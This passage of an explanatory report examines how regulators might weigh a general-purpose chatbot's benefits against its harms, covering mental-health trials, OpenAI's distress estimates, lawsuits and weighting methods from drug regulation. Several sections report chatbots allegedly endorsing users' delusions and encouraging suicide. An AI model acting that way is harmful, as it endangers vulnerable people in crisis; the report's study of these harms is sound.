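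This result is encouraging but tentative. The comparison between ChatGPT and no chatbot was exploratory, and the researchers did not adjust it for testing four outcomes. The simplest adjustment multiplies the p-value of 0.02 by four, which gives 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, to reduce the risk of distress. This was a reasonable precaution, but it means the trial provides little evidence about the people a regulator would most want to know about.

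Reviews that pool many trials find benefits of a similar size. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies with 1,301 participants and found an average reduction in depression of 0.40 standard deviations, but almost no effect on anxiety. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which covers adolescents and young adults, found an average reduction in depression of 0.43. The most reliable results came from chatbots that choose among prewritten replies. The estimate for generative chatbots, such as ChatGPT, was too uncertain to rule out no effect. An assessor can enter a modest short-term benefit for adults with depression, but has much less basis for entering one for teenagers.

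### Signs of distress and studies of harm

In October 2025, OpenAI also estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these percentages amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Together with the 1.2 million who show signs of suicidal planning, these groups add up to almost three million, but the number of distinct people is lower because some show several signs at once. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a yearly total either, since many of the same people may appear week after week.

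The estimates also depend on an automated system that makes mistakes. OpenAI said it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and it did not publish the error rates. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is truly at risk, and that the system detects 90% of them but also flags one in 1,000 of everybody else. Among 800 million users, it would correctly flag 720,000 people and wrongly flag about 799,000, so more than half of the alarms would be false. OpenAI's real error rates may be much better or worse. Clinicians who judged whether the model's replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

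OpenAI's October 2026 figures on teenagers measure time spent on ChatGPT, not distress. Teenagers use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but the second figure may be more relevant to the harm, because nearly one in 50 teenagers is still a large number of people on a product this widely used.

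*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised study of 981 adults by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to type or to speak with one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels.

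This finding is observational, although the study was randomised. The researchers assigned the type of conversation, but participants decided for themselves how long to talk, and someone whose month was going badly may have talked more because of it. Across the whole sample, loneliness fell slightly, but people also socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes. Participants used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the study cannot show what happens to a teenager who talks to it for three hours at a time.

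In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games as a control. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among the 183 participants, and the word games were more habit-forming. This is evidence against a large average harm over a few weeks. It does not rule out severe harm to one person in 10,000, because a trial of 183 people would almost certainly not include such a person. The trial also did not cover longer use, which *Living with AI Companions* (2026) associates with lower well-being and less contact with other people.

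Researchers mainly have individual reports of the most serious harms. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from people who believed that a chatbot had damaged their own mental health or that of someone close to them. In 102 accounts the person seemed to have delusional beliefs, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly endorsed them. Four accounts, all second-hand, described a suicide. The accounts suggest how a chatbot might make a delusion worse, by agreeing with it, but they cannot show how often this happens, because people who had noticed no harm had no reason to respond. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence and found that no study had yet proved that chatbots induce psychosis.

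In its lawsuit, Adam Raine's family also alleges that OpenAI "intentionally" weakened its safeguards before he died, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. A separate suit alleges that a chatbot on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, encouraged a teenager to attempt suicide. One of the best-known deaths linked to that service is that of Sewell Setzer III, who was 14. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that he died in 2024 after an intense relationship with its chatbots. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported in June that several US states have also demanded information from OpenAI about the safety of its users.

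A court can examine the chat logs in a single case in much more detail than any survey could, and may find that the chatbot contributed to a death. An assessor should take such a finding seriously as proof that the harm is possible, but can't infer from it how often the harm occurs.

### Harm to people who never used the system

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases and recorded what the harm was, who suffered it and what went wrong. Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the AI system involved. Those harmed included people whose faces appeared in fake pornography, companies that lost money to impersonators, and magazines swamped with machine-written stories. Someone had used the system maliciously in 198 incidents, or about 40%, while a safety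 feature had failed in only 13.

Li and colleagues conclude that people who choose to use generative AI get most of the benefits at little risk to themselves, while most of the harm falls on others who didn't make that choice. If so, the distribution of benefits and harms is even less like a drug's than the case of a teenager in crisis suggests, because the teenager at least gets some use out of the chatbot.

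But the researchers acknowledge that the incidents do not represent all harm from generative AI. Journalists are more likely to report a sensational deepfake than a quiet decline in someone's mental health. Both databases collect single events, so they tend to miss loneliness, dependence and other harms that build up over months, and these harms may fall mainly on users. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been hurt, the researchers assumed the worst case. Velázquez and colleagues had earlier studied 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found the opposite pattern, with most of the harm falling on users.

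An assessor also has to determine which incidents a particular model could have caused. Fewer than half of the 499 incidents involved systems that produce text. The leading problem for text was false statements presented as fact, whereas for images, audio and video it was malicious use. Where Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to make fake nude images, it was built on an openly available image model. Counting those victims against a chatbot that refuses to make such images would exaggerate its harm, and withholding the chatbot from release would not protect them.

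### Deaths added minus deaths prevented

The count of 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning doesn't measure the chatbot's effect on them. It would be high even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, or if it saved lives, just as a hospital has many dying patients even if it harms none of them.

Rough arithmetic shows how little can be learned from the count. Worldwide, about nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year, or some 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no influence. Many would probably have used it shortly before their deaths, simply because they used it regularly. If the chatbot raised or lowered the number of deaths by 1%, there would be 720 more or fewer a year. Either change would far exceed the number of lawsuits, but it would not be visible in national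 statistics, which vary by more than that for other reasons.

So an assessor needs to estimate the deaths the chatbot adds minus the deaths it prevents. A chatbot could add deaths by encouraging a suicidal person, supplying dangerous information, or taking the place of someone who would have noticed the danger. It could prevent them by calming a person late at night or persuading them to call a crisis line. Added deaths are far easier to see. The family of someone who died can find the conversation and go to court, whereas a person who felt better leaves no record that anyone would recognise as a life saved. The assessor should also record both figures, because the difference alone would hide who is saved and who dies, as with the National Academies' hypothetical opioid.

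The difference also depends on what people would have done without the chatbot, which may be impossible to know in a single case. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Without it, she might have told one of them, who could have tried to help. If so, the chatbot is part of the reason she got no help. But she might also have told nobody, in which case the chatbot was the only place where she could speak.

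Researchers can at least ask groups of people what they would have done without AI. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) analysed online discussions and then surveyed people with psychiatric diagnoses or acute problems, including suicidal thoughts, who had turned to AI when in distress. One of its aims was to find out which circumstances lead them to a chatbot. Such people often struggle to get help in time, so for some of them the alternative may be no help at all, while for others it may be a friend. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle school pupils in one US state, and according to SmarterArticles, between two and four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. Surveys like these cannot include anyone who has died, and people may be wrong about what they would otherwise have done.

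The right comparison also depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether to ban chatbots should compare ChatGPT with having no chatbot. If it is deciding whether to approve a new version, it should compare that version with the old one, which people would otherwise keep using. A model could be harmful compared with no chatbot and still prevent deaths compared with the version it replaces. OpenAI made the second kind of comparison when it estimated that an update had cut poor responses in conversations about suicide by 65%, though it counted responses, not deaths.

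### Studies that could estimate the effect

A randomised trial would give the clearest answer, but suicides are too rare for a trial of ordinary size. At a rate of nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, a trial would need to follow about 18 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase. Even if it recruited only people at 50 times the average risk, it would need more than 350,000 in each group. An ethics committee would also be unlikely to let researchers give suicidal people a product to test whether it increases deaths.

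A more realistic trial would compare two versions of a safeguard that experts consider equally acceptable to test. OpenAI could randomly vary how ChatGPT responds to signs of crisis and, with users' consent, ask them weeks later about suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and whether they had sought help. These outcomes are much more common than deaths, so the trial could be smaller. It would show which version is safer, but not whether having ChatGPT is better than not having it. To find that out, researchers could offer free chatbot access to a random subset of people waiting for treatment, then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they used the chatbot. This avoids comparing eager users with people who stayed away. The Therabot trial came close to this design, but it was too small to detect rare harms and lasted only eight weeks.

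Where randomisation is impossible, researchers can look for situations that resemble it. If a company introduces a safeguard in some countries months before others, researchers can check whether emergency visits for self-harm also change earlier in those countries. They can also match people who start using a chatbot with similar people who do not, and follow both groups. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applies a quasi-experimental approach to social media data. But matching may miss what led someone to start using a chatbot, such as a breakup the week before.

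For deaths, case-control studies are probably the most practical option. Researchers would compare the chatbot use of people who attempted or died by suicide with that of similar people who did not. They could also compare the days before an attempt with earlier days in the same person's life, which removes the influence of anything constant, such as personality or a long-standing diagnosis. But a worsening crisis could lead a person to use the chatbot more, and the study would then wrongly suggest that the chatbot contributed to the attempt. Reading the conversations would help, since they may show whether the chatbot or the user brought up an idea.

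Nearly all of these studies need data that only the company has. A regulator could make access to that data a condition of sale. SmarterArticles reports that in October 2026 a new coalition of psychologists put mental illness, including crises and fatalities, first on its list of urgent topics, and that a paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in July called for comparative trials and standard safety tests. Experts at a World Health Organization workshop also recommended tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence, which a four-week trial cannot do.

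### Attributing small gains to a model

Measuring the benefits raises the same problem of comparison, although people notice it less. If a chatbot saves an office worker an hour, the marginal effect depends on whether a search engine or a rival chatbot would have saved 50 minutes of it, and on what the worker does with the time. Each gain is too small for the worker to measure reliably, and across hundreds of millions of people, an error of a few minutes in the average could change the estimated total from close to nothing to huge.

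When a model contributes to research, the benefit is usually that discoveries come sooner. Mathematicians might have found a model's proof themselves two or fifty years later, and the model deserves credit only for the time saved. Suppose a model helps a drug reach patients one year earlier, the drug has an even chance of approval, and 10,000 patients a year would each gain half a year of life in full health. The expected benefit is 2,500 healthy life-years. Crediting the model with every patient the drug ever treats would make the figure many times larger. Even the smaller figure leaves out the contributions of the chemists, doctors and trial volunteers, without whom the model's suggestion would have been worth nothing.

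An assessor should therefore apply the same standard of evidence to benefits and harms. It would be unfair to discount the lawsuits because they do not prove causation but accept the number of weekly users as proof of benefit, or to demand a controlled trial before crediting ChatGPT with helping anyone but count every user's death against it.

### The table with the evidence filled in

| Group | Benefits | Harms | Quality of evidence | Marginal effect |
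|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who gain from research | Proofs available now; possible new drugs in several years | None specific to this group | Counts of results, with no comparison | Some results arrive sooner; by how much is unknown |
| Adult users in general | Frequent use for a growing range of tasks | Heavier users are lonelier and more dependent | Usage data from OpenAI; Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot | Unknown for benefits and harms |
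| Adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety | Depression score 3.5 points lower with Therabot; 0.44 standard deviations lower with ChatGPT | Therabot staff stepped in 28 times | Short, unblinded trials, as National Elf Service and Kuta and colleagues describe | Modest short-term relief from depression |
| Teenagers | Help with learning; possible relief from depression | Alleged contribution to suicides; a few use it for hours at a time | Company figures and lawsuits; inconclusive results for generative chatbots | Unknown |
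| People in a suicidal, psychotic or manic crisis | Someone to talk to at any hour; referral to help | Alleged encouragement of suicide; endorsement of delusions | Counts of warning signs, lawsuits and self-selected reports | Unknown, even whether it is positive or negative |
| People who never use the model | A share of the gains from research | Fraud, impersonation and fake sexual images | Incident reports from Li and colleagues, which over-represent sensational cases | Unknown; offenders may have other tools |

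Only adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety have a trial-based estimate of the marginal effect, and half of that estimate comes from a product other than ChatGPT. For people in crisis, the assessor can replace "unknown" with a range. As an illustration using the rough figures above, a range from 1% fewer suicides to 1% more would mean anything from 720 deaths prevented to 720 added each year. Working through the decision at both ends would show whether it depends on an effect that nobody has yet measured. If it does, the regulator has a strong reason to require a study of that effect before relaxing any safeguard.

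## Setting weights on outcomes: scoring methods and preference studies

Keeping deaths, depression scores and hours saved in their own units makes the evidence easier to read, but a regulator who must allow or refuse a product still has to compare these outcomes. The FDA's reviewers make that comparison in words. Other methods use numbers, so that outsiders can check the reasoning and see whether slightly different numbers would have changed the decision.

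Most drug decisions do not need extra quantitative analysis. CIOMS's *Benefit-risk balance for medicinal products* (2025), a report by regulators, companies and academics, says such analysis is most useful when benefits and risks are close or very uncertain. A general-purpose model that helps many people and contributes to some deaths would probably meet that condition.

### Scoring a psoriasis drug

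Drug regulators have tested multi-criteria decision analysis more than any other method. It scores each outcome separately and then adds up the scores. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities* (Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips, 2022) reports that PROTECT, a European research project, let its teams choose among several methods to assess six drugs, and that all the teams used this one.

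One of the six was efalizumab, a treatment for moderate to severe psoriasis. It went on sale in Europe in 2004, and the European Commission withdrew it in 2009 after a few patients developed PML, a rare brain infection that is often fatal. In December 2011 a PROTECT team spent a day reassessing it as if they were regulators in early 2009. *IMI Work Package 5* (Phillips and Zafiropoulos, 2013) describes each step.

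The team first chose the options, efalizumab and a placebo. Regulators and the company had also discussed limiting treatment to two years, but no data existed for that option. The team then chose the criteria, five benefits and ten harms that could affect the decision, and left out many side effects that would not.

Each criterion needs a scale with a fixed worst and best level. The scale for one benefit, the share of patients whose psoriasis score fell by at least 75%, ran from 0% to 60%. The scale for PML ran from five cases, the worst level, to none.

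The team then turned each result into a score from 0 to 100. On efalizumab, 29.5% of patients had the 75% improvement, about halfway up the scale, so the drug scored 49. The placebo, at 2.7%, scored 4.5. Nearly all the conversions followed a straight line like this. Three patients on efalizumab had developed PML. On a straight line, the drug would have scored 40 for this, but the participants gave it a lower score because they thought the first few cases mattered more than later ones.

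These scores cannot simply be added, because ten points on the PML scale may matter much more than ten points on the psoriasis scale. So the participants gave each criterion a weight, and a computer combined the weights and scores:

V = Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is an option's score on criterion i, wᵢ is the weight of that criterion, and V is the option's overall score. The weights add up to 1. Efalizumab scored 51 overall and the placebo 31.

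The last step is sensitivity analysis, in which the team changes the weights or the data to see whether the ranking changes. Efalizumab stayed ahead of the placebo after large changes to the weight of any of the 15 criteria except PML. The result depended mainly on the ratio between the psoriasis and PML weights. The participants had given the full psoriasis scale, from 0% to 60% of patients, twice the weight of the full PML scale. With the two weights about equal, the benefits and risks balanced, and any further weight on PML put the placebo ahead.

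That ratio is hard to interpret, because it compares a percentage of patients with a number of cases. Five cases among 1,000 patients are much worse than five among a million, so anyone who sets such a weight needs to know how many people took the drug. The team also limited the combined weight of the two improvement criteria to avoid counting the same benefit twice, since patients with a 75% improvement also appeared among those with a 50% improvement.

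The result does not show that regulators were wrong to withdraw efalizumab. Phillips and Zafiropoulos point out that nobody could reconstruct which data and judgments had led to the 2009 decision. Two of the six participants they list also worked for Merck Serono, whose safety data the team used, and other people might have given PML more weight.

### Why weights depend on the scale

A weight in this formula, which decision analysts call a swing weight, measures how much it matters to move an outcome from the worst level on its scale to the best. Phillips and Zafiropoulos compare it with a conversion between temperature scales. A rise of 100 degrees Celsius is bigger than a rise of 100 degrees Fahrenheit, so adding the two makes sense only after converting them to the same scale.

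Asking people how important an outcome is in general does not provide that conversion. Almost everyone would say that death matters more than tiredness, but this leaves open whether one extra death among a million patients matters more than daily exhaustion for half of them.

*Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, a study of lung cancer patients' preferences, explains the usual procedure for swing weighting. Participants see the worst and best level of each outcome and rank the improvements from one to the other by how much they matter. The top improvement gets 100 points, and participants score the others relative to it. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights.

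The wording of the question affects the answers. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* reports two rounds of interviews, a week apart, with 25 healthcare decision makers in Russia about drugs for rare diseases. Participants rated the importance of ten criteria one at a time and also completed a swing weighting exercise. The two methods ranked the criteria differently.

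### An invented model and two panels

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on the weights. A general-purpose model, through research, gives 100 million people 0.0001 extra healthy life-years each per year. That is about 53 minutes of full health per person, or 10,000 healthy life-years in total. The model also causes 100 extra deaths a year among 2 million vulnerable users. Each person who dies loses 50 healthy life-years, for a total of 5,000.

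All these figures are marginal effects, measured against not releasing the model. Real evidence would be far less certain, but fixed numbers make it possible to change only the weights.

A panel must decide whether to release the model, using deaths and research gain as its two criteria. The scale for deaths runs from 100 a year to none, and the scale for research runs from no gain to 10,000 healthy life-years. Releasing the model therefore scores 0 on deaths and 1 on research, and withholding it scores the reverse.

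If the panel gives 100 points to avoiding the deaths and 80 to the research gain, the weights are 100/180 and 80/180, and not releasing wins by 0.556 to 0.444. If a second panel gives 100 points to the research gain and 60 to avoiding the deaths, the weights are 100/160 and 60/160, and releasing wins by 0.625 to 0.375. Both panels have the same evidence and calculate correctly, so the choice of panel decides the result.

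The result also depends on the scale. Suppose the first panel extends its scale for deaths to 1,000 a year, to leave room for more dangerous models. Releasing this model, with 100 deaths a year, would then score 0.9 on deaths instead of 0. With the old weights, releasing would win by 0.944 to 0.556, although nothing about the model has changed.

Swing weights prevent this error. If every death counts equally, avoiding 1,000 deaths is worth 1,000 points to this panel, compared with 80 for the research gain. Not releasing then again scores higher, at 0.926 to 0.907. The gap is smaller because both options are now far from the worst level on the scale for deaths.

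### Disagreement among experts

Experts also disagreed about the weights in a real decision on ticagrelor, a drug that prevents blood clots but makes bleeding more likely. The FDA had to decide whether people at high risk of a first heart attack or stroke should be able to take it. The main trial followed 19,220 people with diabetes and stable heart disease. *Identification and management of patients at high-risk for cardiovascular disease* reports that 7.7% of those who took ticagrelor with aspirin had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 8.5% of those who took aspirin alone. But 2.2% of the ticagrelor group had major bleeding, compared with 1.0% of the aspirin-only group.

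Armstrong (2021), in *Extending the Product Label for Ticagrelor*, reports that over three years the drug prevents one event for every 138 people treated and causes one major bleed for every 93. Among 10,000 patients, there would be about 72 fewer events and 108 more major bleeds. The drug does more harm than good if the two count equally, but more good than harm if preventing an event is worth more than avoiding about one and a half major bleeds.

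The trial's investigators concluded that the balance was unfavourable, but the FDA approved the wider use in May 2020, using multi-criteria decision analysis for the first time in such a decision. Its analysts divided the events and bleeds into six outcomes, including cardiovascular death, stroke and bleeding in the brain, and the agency's reviewers set the weights. Armstrong notes that the reviewers disagreed substantially, especially about stroke and bleeding in the brain. He also objects that the analysis left out minor and moderate bleeding, which can lead patients to stop treatment.

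Eggers, Krishnamurti and Fischhoff (2026) take a more favourable view in *Applied behavioral and decision sciences*, writing that the exercise led reviewers to re-examine important uncertainties and supported a more confident decision. That is an advantage, though a more confident decision is not necessarily a better one. The FDA has since lost some of its capacity for such work, because the team that ran the analysis no longer existed by April 2025.

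Supporters of the method also argue that people are bad at combining many pieces of information in their heads. *Advancing structured decision-making in drug regulation at the FDA and EMA*, by Angelis and Phillips, cites a review of 136 studies that compared simple formulas with clinicians' predictions. The clinicians did better in only about 5% of them. The paper also describes an analysis of drugs for overactive bladder in which two drugs scored below a placebo because their side effects outweighed their modest benefits, which was not obvious from the separate results.

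But the researchers in those studies could compare each prediction with what later happened, whereas no later event can show how many bleeds are as bad as one stroke. The studies are a good reason to let a computer do the adding, but they don't support any particular set of weights.

Professionals often set the weights. *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment of COVID-19 Vaccines Using the Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a South Korean study, took its weights from 16 of the 54 physicians invited and six employees of companies involved with the vaccines. The panel knew a lot about the vaccines but had no special authority to decide, on everyone else's behalf, how much protection from COVID-19 should count against a side effect.

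### Asking patients to choose

Researchers can also work out weights from patients' choices. In a discrete-choice experiment, patients repeatedly choose between two or more hypothetical treatments that differ in several ways. In an example CIOMS gives from a diabetes study, treatment A causes low blood sugar about once a month and mild nausea for up to three months, with no effect on weight. Treatment B causes low blood sugar about once a week but no nausea, and the patient loses 3 kilograms. The treatments also differ in long-term blood sugar control and in price.

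One choice reveals little, but many choices by many patients show how much each feature matters. In a common statistical model, each treatment has a total value, or utility, which is the sum of the values of its features. The probability of choosing A over B is then:

P(A) = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B))

The probability that a patient chooses A is 50% if the two utilities are equal and about 73% if A's utility is one unit higher. Researchers find the feature values that best fit the choices patients made.

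CIOMS also describes a study of people with early rheumatoid arthritis. They cared most about raising the chance of a major improvement in symptoms from 30% to 70% and cutting the chance of serious joint damage within ten years from 30% to 2%. Like swing weights, these results apply to those ranges, so cutting the chance of joint damage from 4% to 2% would have mattered less.

Researchers can use the same data to calculate the maximum acceptable risk, the highest risk patients would accept in return for a given benefit. Suppose relief from pain adds 2 units of utility, and each percentage point of infection risk takes away 0.5. Patients would then accept a risk of up to 2/0.5, or 4%. Researchers can also measure it more directly by raising the stated risk of a treatment step by step until the patient no longer wants it.

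To assess an actual drug, researchers combine patients' weights with trial results. *Challenges in Conducting Quantitative Patient-Centered Benefit-Risk Assessments*, a case study of leukaemia treatment, explains that this can produce either a net score for the drug or a prediction of how many patients would choose it. An average may hide serious disagreement among patients, so CIOMS recommends looking at how preferences vary. Researchers can do this by grouping patients who make similar choices.

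These studies carry particular authority in medicine because the patients who answer face both the benefit and the risk. Someone who accepts a 4% risk of infection in return for less pain would get the relief and might get the infection. With the invented model, the people who benefit outnumber those at risk by 50 to 1, so a representative survey of 1,000 users would include only about 20 vulnerable ones. The rest would be saying how much risk other people should bear for their benefit.

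A regulator could survey the vulnerable users separately, but they might well refuse the trade. If they also gain the 53 minutes (about 0.0001 years) and want only to maximise their expected healthy time, they would accept at most a 0.0001/50, or one-in-500,000, annual risk of losing 50 years. The model's actual risk to them is 100 deaths among 2 million people, or one in 20,000, which is 25 times as high. The survey would also be difficult to run, because few people have a clear sense of either a one-in-20,000 risk or a gain of 53 minutes spread over a year.

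### Healthy life-years and net health benefit

A regulator can avoid asking for separate weights by converting every outcome into healthy life-years. The net health benefit is the healthy life-years gained minus those lost. For the hypothetical model, this is 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000 healthy life-years per year, so the regulator would release it.

This method also uses weights, though no panel has to choose them. It gives the research gain twice the weight of avoiding the deaths, equivalent to 100 and 50 points. Both invented panels gave the deaths more weight than that. In the first panel's weights, a healthy year lost through death counts 2.5 times as much as one gained in small amounts by many people, and in the second's it counts 1.2 times as much. The panels disagree about release because the answer changes when this ratio reaches 2.

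A supporter of net health benefit would ask the first panel to justify the 2.5, because a regulator who applied it everywhere would reject many policies that increased people's total healthy time. The panel might reply that the 50 years don't include the family's grief, or that it doubts whether 53 minutes make any difference to anyone's life. It might also want to give more weight to losses to people who are already worse off, but that would be a weight on people rather than on outcomes.

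Net health benefit also works only for outcomes that assessors can express as health. The hypothetical research gain is already stated in healthy life-years, but a real assessor would have to estimate how much health a mathematical proof or an hour saved at work eventually produces.

### The disability critique

Most such calculations use the quality-adjusted life-year, which multiplies each year of life by a number for its quality. Full health counts as 1 and death as 0. To find the numbers in between, researchers may ask people how much time they would give up to be free of a condition. Someone who would accept seven years in full health instead of ten years with the condition gives each year with it a value of 0.7.

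Disability advocates object that quality-adjusted life-years make disabled people's lives count for less. If a drug gives two people ten more years each, and one has a permanent disability that lowers the value of each year to 0.7, the drug earns seven quality-adjusted life-years for that person and ten for the other. The National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, opposed the measure on such grounds in 2019. In 2010, Congress had already barred Medicare from using cost per quality-adjusted life-year as a threshold for coverage. Critics also point out that the values often come from the general public, and people without a disability tend to imagine life with one as worse than disabled people say it is.

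Defenders of the measure reply that the numbers rate states of health, not the worth of a person. A low number can also help disabled people. A treatment that raises someone's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.8 scores 0.3 for each year the improvement lasts, but it would score nothing if the measure already rated that person's health at 1.

This is a good answer for treatments that improve health, but it doesn't help a disabled person whose treatment only prolongs life. Using disabled people's own values would reduce the problem, since they would often give higher numbers. But that would also reduce the credit for treatments that relieve the condition.

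Some health economists therefore count every added year of life equally, whatever the person's disability, and adjust for quality only in the years the person would have lived anyway. This removes the objection about longer lives, but it also means that a drug that adds five good years scores no better than one that adds five years in severe pain.

The choice matters for a model whose victims are likely to be ill. If an assessor valued the lives of the invented model's vulnerable users at 0.7 because many of them had depression, each death would count as 35 lost years instead of 50. The total loss would fall from 5,000 to 3,500, and the net benefit would rise from 5,000 to 6,500. The model would look safer only because the people who died had been depressed. The invented figures avoid this by counting 50 full years for each death, and a regulator assessing a real chatbot should do the same.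 Depression can also be temporary, so applying a low value to all 50 years would often be wrong even under the measure's own rules.

### When no one agrees on the weights

If a panel can't agree on the weights, an analyst can try a wide range of them. In stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, the analyst draws thousands of random sets of weights and counts how often each option ranks first. The draws can cover every possible set of weights or only those that fit what the panel agrees on. For instance, if everyone agrees that avoiding the 100 deaths matters more than the research gain, not releasing the invented model ranks first in every draw, so the panel doesn't need exact weights.

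The percentages depend on how the analyst draws the weights. If every weight on deaths from 0 to 1 is equally likely, each option wins half the time, but this reflects the lack of any information about the weights and does not mean that releasing has a 50% chance of being right. If the analyst draws the weight at random from between the two panels' weights, releasing wins about 69% of the time. If the analyst instead draws the ratio of the panels' points at random from the same range, releasing wins about 62% of the time.

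It is often clearer to report the point at which the answer changes. CIOMS describes a version of this for clinical trials, in which a patient who survives without a serious side effect scores 100% and one who dies scores 0%. People disagree about the right score for surviving with a serious side effect, so the researchers calculate the result for every value from 0% to 100% and show where one treatment overtakes the other. Readers can then use their own score.

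CIOMS also describes a simpler method, which compares pairs of patients and counts how often the one on the new treatment did better. This avoids scores, but it would be a poor choice for general-purpose models. If it included gains as small as 53 minutes, it would record nearly everyone as better off with the invented model, and the 100 deaths would hardly change the count. CIOMS warns that a large advantage on a minor outcome can hide a loss on a very important one.

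For the hypothetical model, the most useful turning point is the number of deaths at which the harms begin to outweigh the benefits. The table is based on a fixed research gain and the assumption that each death counts equally.

| Source of the weights | Points for avoiding 100 deaths | Points for the research gain | Score for not releasing | Score for releasing | Deaths a year at which the options tie |
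|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 100 | 80 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 80 |
| Second panel | 60 | 100 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 167 |
| Healthy life-years | 50 | 100 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 200 |

The two panels disagree only if the model causes between 80 and 167 deaths a year. Below 80, both would release it, and above 167, both would refuse. A regulator who knew only that the number was between 20 and 300 would therefore do better to pay for a study of the deaths than to hold another meeting about the weights. If the study found about 100 deaths, the panels would still disagree, and the regulator would have to choose between their weights and explain the choice.

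## Setting weights on people: counting losses to the worse-off for more

A panel might also give more weight to the deaths in the invented model because of who bears the loss. Someone who dies after 20 healthy years has had far less than someone who gets 70, and many people think a loss matters more when it leaves a person that badly off. Economists express this with a distributional weight, a multiplier that makes a gain or loss count for more when it falls on someone worse off. Governments have applied such weights mainly to money, and health economists have adapted the idea to years of life.

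### British weights on income

An extra £1,000 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing its own proposals, gives a formula for this:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

The exponent describes how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. At 0, every pound counts equally. At 1, a pound counts twice as much for someone with half the income. At 1.3, a group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.5, and a group with twice the median gets about 0.4.

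Suppose a policy costs each household in the richer group £100 and gives each household in the poorer group £60. Without weights, it loses £40 for each pair of households. With weights, the £60 counts as £148 and the £100 as £41, so the policy gains £107. Analysts must show both results, so that ministers can see how much the weights change the outcome.

In practice, officials rarely use distributional weights. Since 2003 the Green Book had asked analysts to justify leaving them out, but *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu, 2026) found them in only five of 489 British analyses from 2016 to 2020, and in none of the 418 American and European Union analyses. Most of the five concerned policies that moved income between rich and poor. The study generally left out tax and spending decisions, where weights may be more common. Still, the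 Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) reviews a method for applying them to transport projects.

### The American guidance of 2023

US agencies follow Circular A-4 when they analyse the costs and benefits of a regulation. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issued it in 2003. That version encourages agencies to work out who gains and who loses, but it doesn't mention weights.

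In November 2023 the OMB revised Circular A-4 to allow agencies to use these weights. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that the revision recommended an exponent of 1.4, slightly higher than the British one. Agencies still had to report unweighted results, and could not treat the weighted result as the main one if it was less informative. The OMB defended the change partly by saying that Britain had used weights "for two decades", but the count by Cecot and colleagues suggests that Britain had little experience of using them for regulation. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) also discusses the data and modelling problems agencies would have faced.

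They had little time to try, because the new circular applied to proposed rules only from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules only from January 2025. That same month, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directing the OMB to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 text. The OMB did so on 12 February 2025, according to the White House list of OMB memos, and no newer version appears to have replaced the 2003 text by late 2026. A US agency can therefore still report that a rule hurts a vulnerable group, but the circular no longer includes a formula for giving that harm more weight.

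### Weights on years of healthy life

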